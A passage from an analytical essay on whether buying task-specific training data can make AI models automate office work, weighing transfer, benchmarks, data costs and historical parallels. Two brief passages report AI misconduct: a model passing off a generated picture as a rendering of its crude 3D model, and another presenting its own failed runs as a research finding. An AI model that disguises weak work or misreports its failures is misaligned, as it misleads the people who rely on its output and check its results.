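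Amodei bases his argument on the early history of language models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a fairly narrow collection of literary text, and as he remembers it, getting better at predicting that text didn't help much with other kinds. Generalisation appeared when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad selection of web pages. For example, GPT-2 could continue a list of house sizes and prices, which amounts to a rough statistical regression, even though nobody had taught it to do that.

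Like Douglas, Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change. Developers began with mathematics contests, moved on to programming and are now adding many other kinds of task. He expects models to generalise more as the range of tasks widens, and says Anthropic's models already generalise a good deal from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. He is less certain about the hardest tasks without checkable answers, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

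The experiments on variety support part of this argument by showing that a wider range of practice helps more than extra practice of one kind. But OpenAI could widen GPT-2's training by collecting pages people had already written on almost every subject. For reinforcement learning, somebody has to build the environments and graders, so a developer may run out of money or experts before reaching a comparable range. The web also had some text about most occupations, whereas a collection of environments may have nothing on many of them.

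The companies' spending on lessons in Excel and web browsing is consistent with two views of how well models generalise. In a December 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel took it as a sign that the companies expect models to go on generalising poorly. Amodei would buy the same lessons as part of a broad sample. Later purchases could help show who is right, because on Amodei's view each new occupation should need less data of its own than the one before.

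### The missing public trend

Patel's other objection is that pre-training had a clear public record and reinforcement learning has none. In pre-training, a model's error in predicting text fell smoothly as the computing used to train it grew by many orders of magnitude, so developers could estimate how well a larger model would perform before they paid for it.

Amodei replied that Anthropic sees equally regular gains from reinforcement learning on a wide variety of tasks. He called the pattern log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. But he gave no figures in the interview, and he didn't say whether Anthropic had kept the tested kinds of task out of training. This matters because a model could improve steadily at every task it practises without improving at others.

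Attempts to estimate the trend from public information have given discouraging but uncertain results. Toby Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing to match the improvement from one generation of GPT models to the next. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns against relying on such estimates, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computing axis and the charts contained few points. Training methods have probably also become more efficient since. The main chart showed scores on a mathematics contest after training on similar problems, so it helps little in predicting far transfer.

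He and colleagues have since published trends for tasks kept out of training, which answers part of Patel's objection. But their models were small, and their data covered a far narrower range than the pre-training results did. They are confident about the order of the three values of α but don't claim the values themselves will hold elsewhere.

### What outsiders can't see

The leading developers don't publish their full training sets, so outsiders can't tell how much of a model's improvement comes from transfer between tasks. If a new model prepares better tax returns, its developer may have bought thousands of tax exercises, or the model may have improved through practice at other work. The first explanation would mean that developers still have to collect data task by task, and the second would mean that fewer tasks need their own data.

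Secrecy also weakens the evidence from public experiments. Researchers know which tasks they left out of their own training, but they usually start from a model whose developer hasn't disclosed all of its earlier training. GLM 4.6's developer might already have trained it on tasks like those in Toolathlon before Surge trained it on the support desk. Surge's training could then have revived an old skill, which would be easier than teaching a new one.

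Most of these experiments also used models far smaller than the ones companies sell, and it isn't clear which way this biases the results. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more on the subjects they were trained on, without a matching improvement on other subjects, but their largest model had 32 billion parameters. Mehta and colleagues found substantial transfer in a model more than ten times that size.

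A leading developer could run a much better test by training two copies of a large model in the same way, but removing everything about insurance claims from one copy's reinforcement learning data. If that copy handled claims almost as well as the other, the developer could stop buying data on them. Repeating the test for 20 or 30 very different occupations would give a reasonable estimate of how many entries on the list need their own data.

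## What good data has achieved where it is plentiful

Without a test like that, the evidence for the first premise, that good data is enough to teach a model a task, comes mostly from experience. Better data may explain much of language models' progress so far. Software, where developers have more good data than in any other field, shows how much such data has improved the models.

### How much progress came from better data

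Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in computing and "algorithmic progress", which in practice means anything else that lets a model reach the same level with less computing. The label can mislead, because the improvement may be in the data. In its newsletter, Epoch AI credits the best version of this argument to the researcher Beren Millidge, who made it in August 2025. Developers had moved from training models on almost raw web pages to using heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the skills they wanted, while model designs had changed much less. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 3 performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, which is about two years older, despite having a very similar design. But Alibaba also trained Qwen 3 on much more text, so this comparison can't separate the effect of better data from that of more computing.

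Researchers published a more direct comparison in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text, then trained small models using combinations of old and new recipes and text. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest recipe was for OLMo 2, an open model, and the newest collection was UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and uses much more sophisticated filtering. The researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

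At the largest computing budget tested, the newest data cut the computing a model needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while the newest recipe cut it by a factor of only 3.7. These gains overlapped, so using the newest data and recipe together improved efficiency by about 15 times over the six years (1.57 times a year), little more than the data achieved alone.

The researchers gave several reasons for caution. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits more from careful text selection than a large one does. Much of the work on recipes also went into making very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment on small models misses. Most of the collections were drawn from the same crawl of the web, so the experiment mainly measured filtering. Filtering can't supply text that nobody has written, such as the pages a developer would need to teach a model payroll.

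One result does support DePue's emphasis on coverage. A collection called the Pile, which includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older Reddit collection. The researchers suspect this is because their tests used ordinary English prose. The Pile might have done better on a test of legal work, so which data is better may depend on the task.

### The case for algorithms

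Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) at MIT FutureTech, the group behind the survey of office tasks, give algorithms much more of the credit in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed innovations from a small model, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. But they found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improved faster with scale than the older LSTM (long short-term memory network) it replaced, and they projected that growing advantage to the scale of training in 2023.

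| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency by 2023 |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| New balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Other changes they counted | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total. Gundlach and colleagues estimated from other research that better datasets raised efficiency at most about threefold, but they considered this too uncertain to include. Data selection might explain part of the remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000.

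Their experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI is wary of projecting the results across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test datasets, so they can't rule out a larger role for data. The second change in the table is partly about data, because developers had been following a rule that made models too big for their training text, and they corrected this by using more text.

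Epoch AI thinks both explanations are partly right. It points out that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than algorithms that need scale do.

Even the MIT result is compatible with Douglas's view that present algorithms are sufficient, since it attributes most of the progress to two old ideas that became more valuable as developers bought more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm achieves nothing until developers have enough computing power to use it. In that case, though, computing power could limit progress more than data does. All these estimates concern pre-training, while most task-specific data goes into post-training, so testing the premise also requires evidence from particular kinds of work.

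### Software as the test case

Models' scores on recent tests look surprisingly mixed, though models should be best at software if skill follows from data. *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*, an article on the Polish technology site Tabletowo, gives these results for two leading models in November 2026.

| Test | Type of work | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
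| FrontierCode | Changing existing code | 45.6% | 44.2% |
| AutomationBench | Business processes | 51.4% | 52.4% |
| BenchCAD Core | Making 3D parts from drawings | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Harvey LAB-AA | Legal analysis | 7.2% | 15.0% |

These scores can't be used to rank the fields, because the tests differ in difficulty and scoring. On the legal test, a single serious factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the main score for that assignment to zero, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. People also write harder coding tests once models pass the old ones. The FrontierCode result shows only that the best models still fail many programming tasks. Similarly, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra led the paper's benchmark of 11 specialised fields overall but was bad at software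 engineering.

Scores can also rise quickly outside software. In September, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* gave Fable 5.1 a score of 31.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Two months later, the model's successor scored 20 points higher. Anthropic may have bought data on business processes, or the score may have risen for other reasons.

Measures of finished software are less impressive than measures of coding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. A gap of this size could arise simply because coding is only part of the work. Suppose writing code takes 36 per cent of the time needed for a release. If AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, the new time is

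0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of the old one, so a team can release about 1.3 times as often. This is only an illustration, since 180 per cent is the highest figure they found and more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster coding.

Missing data could explain some of the gap. Public projects contain finished code and tests, but rarely the conversations in which a team decided a feature wasn't worth building. Tests also don't detect bad design. Recordings of experienced programmers reviewing code might help with both problems. But training data wouldn't make a customer try a new version sooner, or create demand for more releases. If firms let models review code as well as write it and still didn't release much more, delays and weak demand would be the more likely explanations.

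### GDPval and expert parity

OpenAI built the GDPval benchmark to compare models with professionals in many fields (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 per cent of American GDP. Within each sector, they considered occupations in which at least 60 per cent of the work is digital and chose those with the highest total pay. To estimate the digital share, they used GPT-4o to classify each occupation's O\*NET tasks, and weighted the tasks by importance, relevance and frequency. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

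Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually some files, and the professional's finished product, such as a slide deck or spreadsheet. The tasks take a person seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's product with the professional's, with neither labeled. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

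Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first GDPval results, with graders judging 47.6 per cent of its products as good as or better than the professional's. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), but the economic effects of AI remained small. OpenAI has since built a harder internal version, GDPval v2, which uses longer projects from fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

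Parity means that graders considered the model's work at least as good as the expert's about half the time. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model can do the expert's job, because a model could reach parity and still make a disastrous mistake in one piece of work out of 20. If the employer can't tell in advance which one, somebody has to check all of them.

The choice of tasks in GDPval also favours the models. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people, which are the kinds of work developers have the most trouble obtaining data for. The prompt also supplies all the necessary context, and models did worse when given less. GDPval is therefore good evidence for the premise where data is relatively easy to get, but weak evidence elsewhere.

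Some of the models' failures had little to do with training data. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work carefully and look at its files as images, the share of its products that graders preferred rose by 5 percentage points. The instructions applied to any office task and required no new examples.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on tests like GDPval to make models more useful. But they consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that a profession can be automated. Jobs also include tasks that no benchmark covers, and people can spend more time on those. Epoch AI gives the example of preparing for its podcast. If a model wrote better questions than the staff, the hard part would become understanding the guest's answers well enough to ask good follow-ups.

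### The Remote Labor Index

Another test of computer work has produced much lower scores. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 complete projects, mostly from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork, in fields including architecture, video, product design, data analysis and games. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files, the freelancer's finished work, and a record of the time and cost. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost about $633, though half took less than 11.5 hours. The collection excludes physical work, projects that involved talking to a client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

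For Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three trained evaluators compare the model's product with the freelancer's on each project and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. In the first results, from October 2025, the best system met this standard on only 2.5 per cent of the projects, although Claude Opus 4.1 was close to parity on GDPval at about the same time. The *RLI* reports that 45.6 per cent of the failures involved poor quality, such as childlike drawings, and 35.7 per cent involved incomplete work, such as shortened videos. The successes were mainly in audio, image generation, report writing and finding data.

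By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, ahead of Opus 4.8 with 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 with 6.3 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise came from more favourable test conditions. The budget per project was originally $30, but the newer models had $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. They could also use more than 30 professional programs and had a second AI agent to criticise their drafts. Apart from the budget, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were tested under much the same conditions, so most of the difference between their scores probably comes from the models.

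The low scores fit DePue's view that models are weak where data is scarce. The web has many finished images and videos, but few recordings of designers making them in professional software. These projects are also harder to grade than code. In one, GPT-5.5 was supposed to submit a rendering of its 3D model of a bathroom. The 3D model was crude, and GPT-5.5 instead submitted an attractive picture it had made with an image generator. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice.

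The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators and adjusted it to match their scores for older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, nearly three times the score from the human evaluators. A developer who used such a judge as the grader for reinforcement learning would probably teach models to produce work that looks better than it is. Until graders improve, developers may be unable to train on design work as effectively as on code, even if they have plenty of briefs and finished designs.

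Clients on Upwork are using AI, but they still hire freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting, with larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects.

### Would equal data make models as good at accounting?

Writing is a more useful comparison than software for evaluating DePue's claim about accounting. Software has automatic tests as well as plentiful data, so it can't settle the claim. The internet has more prose than anything else, but no program can reliably determine whether an article is good.

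In February 2026 a writer at Epoch AI asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write one of his earlier articles from data he supplied. After giving about 40 comments over two rounds of feedback, he still thought it would be easier to start again. He suggested that progress could be slower in writing than in coding, partly because companies find progress in writing harder to measure. He tested only one article, on a model that is no longer current, and the problems also included faulty graphs and the model's limited knowledge of his preferences. DePue could add that the web contains finished articles but few of the drafts and editors' comments that led to them. Even so, the example suggests that plentiful data isn't enough on its own.

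*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found a similar pattern across more of the institute's work. Models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. The best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average, but staff would have rejected or revised every product. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs gave no answer, and then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models in a later round met the standard for employees.

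Basic chart-making is the one clear success. Epoch removed this task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates the work. A chart is clearly defined and easy to check, so this success doesn't show whether the data or the checking mattered more.

Accounting would be a good test because a program can check whether a bank reconciliation matches the statement, but an expert has to judge whether an auditor asked the right questions about a suspicious invoice. If a developer collected equally good examples of both tasks and the model learned them equally well, this would support DePue. If the model mastered reconciliations but remained poor at audits, the ability to check the work would matter more than he allows. He could count graders as part of the data, but then equally good data for both tasks might require graders that nobody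 yet knows how to build.

Even if DePue is right, equal data on accounting would only make models as good at it as they are at programming. Models can now save programmers a great deal of time, but people still need to decide what to do and check the result. DePue could reply that programming data also has gaps and that models will improve as developers fill them.

In a fair test, therefore, practising accountants would first agree on what complete data would include, such as step-by-step records from many kinds of firm, corrected mistakes and graders that match expert judgement. Senior programmers would do the same for software, and the developer would collect both sets of data to the same standard. After training, members of each profession would judge the model's work on new projects in their field, chosen so that the accounting and software projects take people about the same time. DePue's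 claim would be wrong if accountants rejected, say, 60 per cent of the work while programmers rejected 30 per cent, and more accounting data of the agreed kinds did not narrow the gap.

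## What complete coverage would cost

The fourth premise is that the data costs less than the work is worth. Douglas thought this was obvious because office salaries are so large, and a rough estimate of the total mostly supports him. But developers choose which tasks to cover, and some tasks could cost more to cover than a developer would earn from them.

### Building the estimate

The data for a complete list of tasks would cost

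tasks × variants per task × items per variant × price per item.

An item is one demonstration, or one practice exercise with its grader. A variant is a form of the task that needs its own data, such as valuing a bank when the model has only learned to value manufacturers. The developer also has to pay for the computing to train on each item, and has to replace items that go out of date.

The three cases below are illustrations, not forecasts. They use O\*NET's current count of 18,838 tasks, prices within suppliers' usual range, and the $2,400 of computing per item that Erdil and colleagues expected. The numbers of variants and items, the ten hours of expert work per item, and the upkeep are guesses. The upkeep assumes that the developer replaces a fifth of the items every year and trains on the new ones.

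| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants per task | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Items per variant | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Price per item | $500 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Total items | 1.9 million | 18.8 million | 377 million |
| Data | $0.9 billion | $18.8 billion | $754 billion |
| Computing | $4.5 billion | $45 billion | $904 billion |
| Data and computing | $5.5 billion | $64 billion | $1,658 billion |
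| Upkeep per year | $1.1 billion | $13 billion | $332 billion |
| Expert labour | 9,400 years | 94,000 years | 1.9 million years |

The low case of $500 an item is probably too cheap for ten hours of work, because paying the expert $50 an hour would leave nothing for engineers or the supplier's margin. The list also includes physical work such as plumbing, and the prices of office exercises are a poor guide to the cost of recording it. Covering only the 11,768 office tasks in the MIT study would cut every total by a little more than a third.

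The labour in the middle case is large but not impossible. If Mercor's contractors together work about 40,000 hours a day, an estimate based on their pay, they would need 13 years to produce the items in the middle case and more than 250 years in the high case.

### Which assumptions matter most

Data alone costs 800 times as much in the high case as in the low case. Variants account for a factor of 20, items for 10, and price for 4. The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the middle case.

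| Change to the middle case | Data and computing |
|---|---|
| None | $64 billion |
| Price of $2,000 per item | $83 billion |
| Computing of $100 per item | $21 billion |
| Computing of $12,000 per item | $245 billion |
| 10,000 items per task | $641 billion |
| 20 variants per task | $1,281 billion |
| Each task's data also teaches ten other tasks | $5.8 billion |

Doubling the price of data raises the total by less than a third, because computing costs more than the data does. The estimate of the computing cost could also be far too high or far too low. Greenblatt's range for hard software tasks includes $100 per item. But Erdil and colleagues cite Epoch AI's observation that the amount of text models write per task was growing about fivefold a year. If that growth lasted a year longer than they allowed for, at the same price per token, the cost would rise to $12,000.

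A thousand items per task may be too few. Surge's 1,000 support exercises raised a model's success rate at the same support desk from 25 to 37 per cent, still far below what an employer would want. If mastery took 10,000 items, the middle case would cost ten times as much, so the guess of a thousand deserves as much suspicion as the number of variants.

The number of variants depends mostly on transfer. In the middle case, 1,000 items cost $3.4 million, so teaching all 55,000 combinations in the tax-return example separately would cost $187 billion for that one task. If a model could learn the 87 subjects separately and combine them, teaching it would cost about $300 million.

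Transfer between tasks also divides the total. If each task's data also trains a model for ten others, without overlap, the total is divided by 11. A more gradual effect would save nearly as much. If each new occupation needed 1 per cent less data than the one before, all 923 would cost as much as 100 at full price, and the middle case would fall to about $7 billion. The last occupations would then need almost no data, which may be too optimistic for physical work.

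The published experiments don't show how much to divide by. Gains on other tasks ranged from 7 to 60 per cent of the gain on the training tasks, but higher test scores don't translate directly into a number of exercises that a developer can skip.

### Against present spending and wages

In the middle case, the data would cost $18.8 billion, which is less than three years of spending at DePue's estimate of $7 billion a year for all suppliers. Buying it would probably take longer, because suppliers' revenues include work by non-experts and sales to customers other than AI developers, as Forethought points out. The $45 billion of computing is a little more than Anthropic would spend on computing in a year at its third-quarter 2026 rate, though Anthropic also needs that computing for other things.

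In the high case, collecting the data would take over a century at the present rate of data spending. At the $100 billion a year that DePue forecasts for 2030, it would take seven and a half years, and much of the early data would be out of date by the end.

All three totals are small compared with wages. *You Better Mechanize* quotes the announcement by Mechanize's founders, which put the pay of American workers at around $18 trillion a year and the world's at around $60 trillion. The founders were describing the size of their market, so they had a reason to choose large figures, but even half the American figure would far exceed the high case's total. At $18 trillion a year, American workers earn the middle case's $64 billion in less than a day and a half, and the high case's total in about five weeks. At the high case's prices, each task would need about 217 variants for the total cost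 to equal one year of American pay.

Employers would not save all of that pay, because people would still do many of the tasks or check the results. If the data replaced work worth only 1 per cent of American pay, or $180 billion a year, the middle case would pay for itself within about five months. The high case never would, because its upkeep alone costs $332 billion a year. Douglas's comparison of totals therefore holds easily if tasks have few variants, but if they have many, whether it holds depends on how much work the model takes over.

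### Savings that the developer doesn't keep

These comparisons count the whole saving as a return on the data, but the developer receives only what customers pay for the model. If several companies sell a model that can do payroll, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it, and most of the saving goes to employers and their customers.

Rivals may also catch up quickly. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel cites an Epoch AI finding that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. He thinks the gap is small because most progress comes from data, and a rival can copy the benefits of that data by training on a finished model's answers. The rival can't copy details of the model's design this way. If he is right, a developer that pays accountants for 1,000 exercises gives competitors some of the benefit as soon as it sells the resulting model.

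The investor Sarah Guo, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Automation's Asymptote*, expects any work that developers can measure and train on to become a commodity. Open models would take over the work that many models already do well and whose answers are public. She sees the best opportunity in difficult work that can be checked only against a firm's private data. This weakens the case for buying data for everything, because the clear graders that help one developer teach a task also help its rivals.

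A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer spends $3.4 million to cover a task and can charge a third of the wages its customers save, after running costs. After four months, rivals push its profit on the task to zero. It then breaks even only if employers were spending

$3.4 million × 3 × 3 = $30.6 million

a year on the task. If it could keep its lead for five years, about $2 million a year would be enough.

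The average task passes this test easily. Dividing $18 trillion by 18,838 tasks gives about $955 million of American pay for each. If each task has 20 variants, the average falls to $48 million per variant. At the high case's prices, the break-even point rises to about $40 million, so the average variant would still be worth covering, but only just. Since a few common variants usually account for much of the work, most would fall below the average, and many would lose money. Foreign customers would make more of them worthwhile.

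A developer might cover some of these anyway. It sells one model for many purposes, so a customer might subscribe because the model handles a rare kind of tax return as well as the common ones. DePue's argument about completing a whole job is another reason. But neither reason justifies covering every variant at any price, so a developer that wanted a profit would stop short of complete coverage.

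### Billions of uses, or a few hundred

Patel argues that many tasks of an analyst or accountant are common enough to be worth training a model on, however inefficient the training is, because the model can use what it learns in billions of sessions.

The number of uses therefore matters more than training efficiency. The table spreads the same $3.4 million over three hypothetical tasks and leaves out running costs and upkeep.

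| Task | Uses before the data is obsolete | Training cost per use |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a common customer complaint | 1 billion | 0.3 cents |
| Preparing an unusual kind of tax return | 100,000 | $34 |
| Rescheduling maintenance at one factory | 1,000 | $3,400 |

For the complaint, training would cost only 34 cents per use even if it were a hundred times less efficient. For the tax return, $34 is probably less than an accountant would charge. The factory would do better to have its planner spend a few hours on each schedule. If a model could learn the job from 10 examples instead of 1,000, training would cost $34 per use, and the factory might buy the model.

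Patel's macrophage example is most persuasive here. A laboratory may have only a few thousand slides prepared in its particular way, too few to recoup the cost of teaching a model to read them. Unless transfer or a good prompt makes that training unnecessary, automating the task remains uneconomic, even though a model could learn it with present methods.

Patel says the amount of unfamiliar work varies between jobs. He says some jobs, such as bank teller and travel agent, were predictable enough for older technology to automate. He puts software engineering at the other end, because programmers deal every day with problems far from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, when he wrote, largely because AI makes their work more useful.

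### Vision tasks that were worth automating

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, worked out task by task which jobs for computer vision would pay. Their prices date from 2022 and 2023, and they assumed that each firm would adapt its own vision model, so their results now belong to history. Their method is still useful:

1. They searched O\*NET for work that a vision system could do, such as checking trays for missing items, and found 420 tasks.
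2. They asked people who knew each task how accurate a worker had to be and what it would cost to gather more examples.
3. They estimated how much data a system would need to match that accuracy, then added the cost of computing, engineers and yearly retraining.
4. They compared the cost over five years with the pay of the workers who did the task.

A firm gains from automating a task only if it does enough of that task to spread the fixed costs. Svanberg and colleagues call the break-even point the *minimum viable scale*. In their example, a bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 each, and they spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that did this would save about $14,000 a year. But the engineering would cost $1,765,000 up front and $242,840 a year for maintenance, or nearly $3 million over five years. About 43 such bakeries would have to share one system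 for the savings to cover just the engineering costs.

Svanberg and colleagues found that only 23 per cent of the pay for vision tasks across American businesses went to work that a firm could profitably automate. The share rose only to 49 per cent when they assumed that the data and computing were free and that a much smaller engineering team could do the job. For the remaining half, the work in each firm was worth too little to justify even a cheap system, so good data alone would not have made those tasks worth automating.

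General-purpose models change this result because one developer can teach a skill and sell it to every bakery. The bakery still needs a camera and someone to connect the model to its work, but it doesn't need to train a model. Sharing helps less when every firm does the task differently. For upkeep, Svanberg and colleagues assumed that retraining once a year would take about as much fine-tuning as the original training. If a developer had to replace all its data that often, the middle case would cost $64 billion every year.

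A later study by some of the same researchers allowed firms to automate part of a task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated the share of working time a vision model would save as

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req).

Each H measures uncertainty about the right answer. H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is what remains after the model has looked, and H_req is what remains after a competent worker has finished. An inspector who has to choose between "sound" and "defective", with both equally likely, starts with an uncertainty of 0.69. If a competent inspector reduces it to 0.10 and the model reduces it to 0.22, the model saves

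(0.69 − 0.22) / (0.69 − 0.10) ≈ 0.80,

or 80 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues trained vision models of different sizes on different amounts of data to see how quickly the uncertainty fell. For a choice between two categories, they estimated that a small system trained on 25,000 images would save 80 per cent of the work. Four times as many images, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times larger raised the saving only to 91 per cent. For a choice among 500 categories, the same increases raised the saving from 35 to 75 per cent.

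Because the last few points cost so much, firms in the model often stop early and leave the rest of the work to people. A firm acting alone could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11 per cent of the pay for vision tasks, mostly by automating tasks in part. The earlier study used a different cost model, so this figure doesn't show that automation had become less attractive since then. When all the firms doing a task share one system, the percentage that is profitable to automate rises sharply.

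This conclusion conflicts with DePue's view that the last 1 per cent can justify a very high price. The disagreement stems partly from Li and colleagues' assumption that a person who takes over from a model continues from where it stopped and spends time only on the remaining uncertainty. But an accountant who can't tell which figures are wrong has to check all of them. Partial automation then saves much less than the formula implies, and a dataset that removed the need for checking would be worth more.

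### Cyc's hand-entered knowledge

In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an earlier attempt to supply a machine with knowledge piece by piece. Its aim was to give a computer common sense. A program may need to be told, for example, that a person who has died will not buy anything else. Staff wrote facts and rules about everyday life in a formal language, and a program drew conclusions from them.

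Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn most of the rest by reading. People have estimated that the effort took roughly 2,000 years of work and $200 million over four decades. Cyc found some commercial uses, but it never stopped needing its human authors. Douglas's hope that the need for task-specific data will shrink as the list grows resembles Lenat's. A developer that budgets for the first 100 occupations on that basis could find that the next 800 cost just as much.

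There are good reasons to expect a different result this time. A language model starts with what it has learned from trillions of tokens, and it can find patterns in examples that nobody has stated as rules. Researchers have also measured improvement on tasks outside the training data, though it is often small. The middle case would take about 47 times as much human work as Cyc, so we can't tell from Cyc what would happen at that scale. Cyc is still a reason to check whether the cost of adding each new occupation is falling before paying for the whole list.

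### Driving as a single occupation

The middle case allows an average of $69 million, including computing, for each of O\*NET's 923 occupations. Developers have spent more than that on driving. General Motors alone spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, its driverless taxi business, before it stopped funding the service in December 2024. If every occupation cost $10 billion, the total would be $9.2 trillion, or about half a year's pay for all American workers.

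Driving also shows how much more data machines can need than people. Patel writes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 earlier years of physical experience.

Cruise's spending is a poor estimate of the price of training data, because it also paid for cars, sensors, engineers and tests on public roads. Driving is also unusually demanding, because a car has to handle rare events correctly and immediately, and a mistake can kill someone before a person has time to check it. An accountant can usually correct a model's bank reconciliation the next morning, so the model can be useful long before it is reliable enough to work alone.

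Driving has a huge market to spread these costs over, and Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver. The same spending would be much harder to justify for a smaller occupation that needs equal reliability. If 5,000 people did the work and earned $100,000 each, $10 billion would pay all of them for 20 years.

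## How forecasts change with assumptions about data

Bricken expected AI to automate office tasks by about 2030 even if research stopped. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, told Patel in 2025 that in about 2045 AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does. Erdil was describing a more demanding goal, but he also thought developers had much more left to work out.

Forecasters disagree partly because they make different assumptions about data. Developers may have free access to records of work, have to pay for them, or be unable to get them. Training on one task may help mostly with similar tasks, or it may also help with tasks in other occupations. Models' sample efficiency may stay at its current level, or it may improve until they can learn a job from about as much experience as a person needs.

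### Five combinations

The table shows five of the 12 possible combinations of these assumptions. None of the five assumes that models learn as efficiently as people but transfer little, because Forethought suspects that poor sample efficiency and poor transfer are closely connected.

| Assumptions | Automated first | What delays the rest | Can it learn new tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed records, narrow transfer, present efficiency | Software, and office tasks that experts can recreate | Firms' private methods, rare cases, too few experts | No, only listed tasks |
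| Priced records, narrow transfer, present efficiency | Common office tasks | Rare variants, poor graders, little robot data | No, only listed tasks |
| Priced records, broad transfer, present efficiency | Most office work that is easy to check | Firm-specific skills, slow results | Similar ones, but it doesn't retain them |
| Closed records, broad transfer, human-level efficiency | Jobs at firms that let a model learn on site | Each firm has to teach its own model | Yes |
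| Open records, broad transfer, human-level efficiency | Nearly all office work | Robots, slow results, law | Yes |

If records stay closed, developers have only the public internet and what experts can produce from their own knowledge. A model could learn from these how to prepare an ordinary tax return for an invented client, but not how a particular customs broker gets difficult shipments released. If developers can pay for records, they will probably start with the most common tasks. In the middle case of the earlier cost estimate, making the records free would save at most $18.8 billion of the $64 billion total, because the rest is spent on computing.

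Broad transfer could reduce that total to about $6 billion. A model could then do many tasks similar to those it had practised, but it would still start each session without what it had learned in the previous one.

The estimate would change most if models learned as efficiently as humans. If a model needed 10 examples of each task instead of 1,000, covering the official list would take about 190,000 examples, which Mercor's contractors could produce in 47 days instead of 13 years. Even with 20 variants of every task, the examples would cost only $3.8 billion. A firm that refused to sell its records could teach a model from its own files, since a few cases of each kind would be enough. Open records would still help with problems that each firm sees only once in several years.

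### Where the forecasters stand

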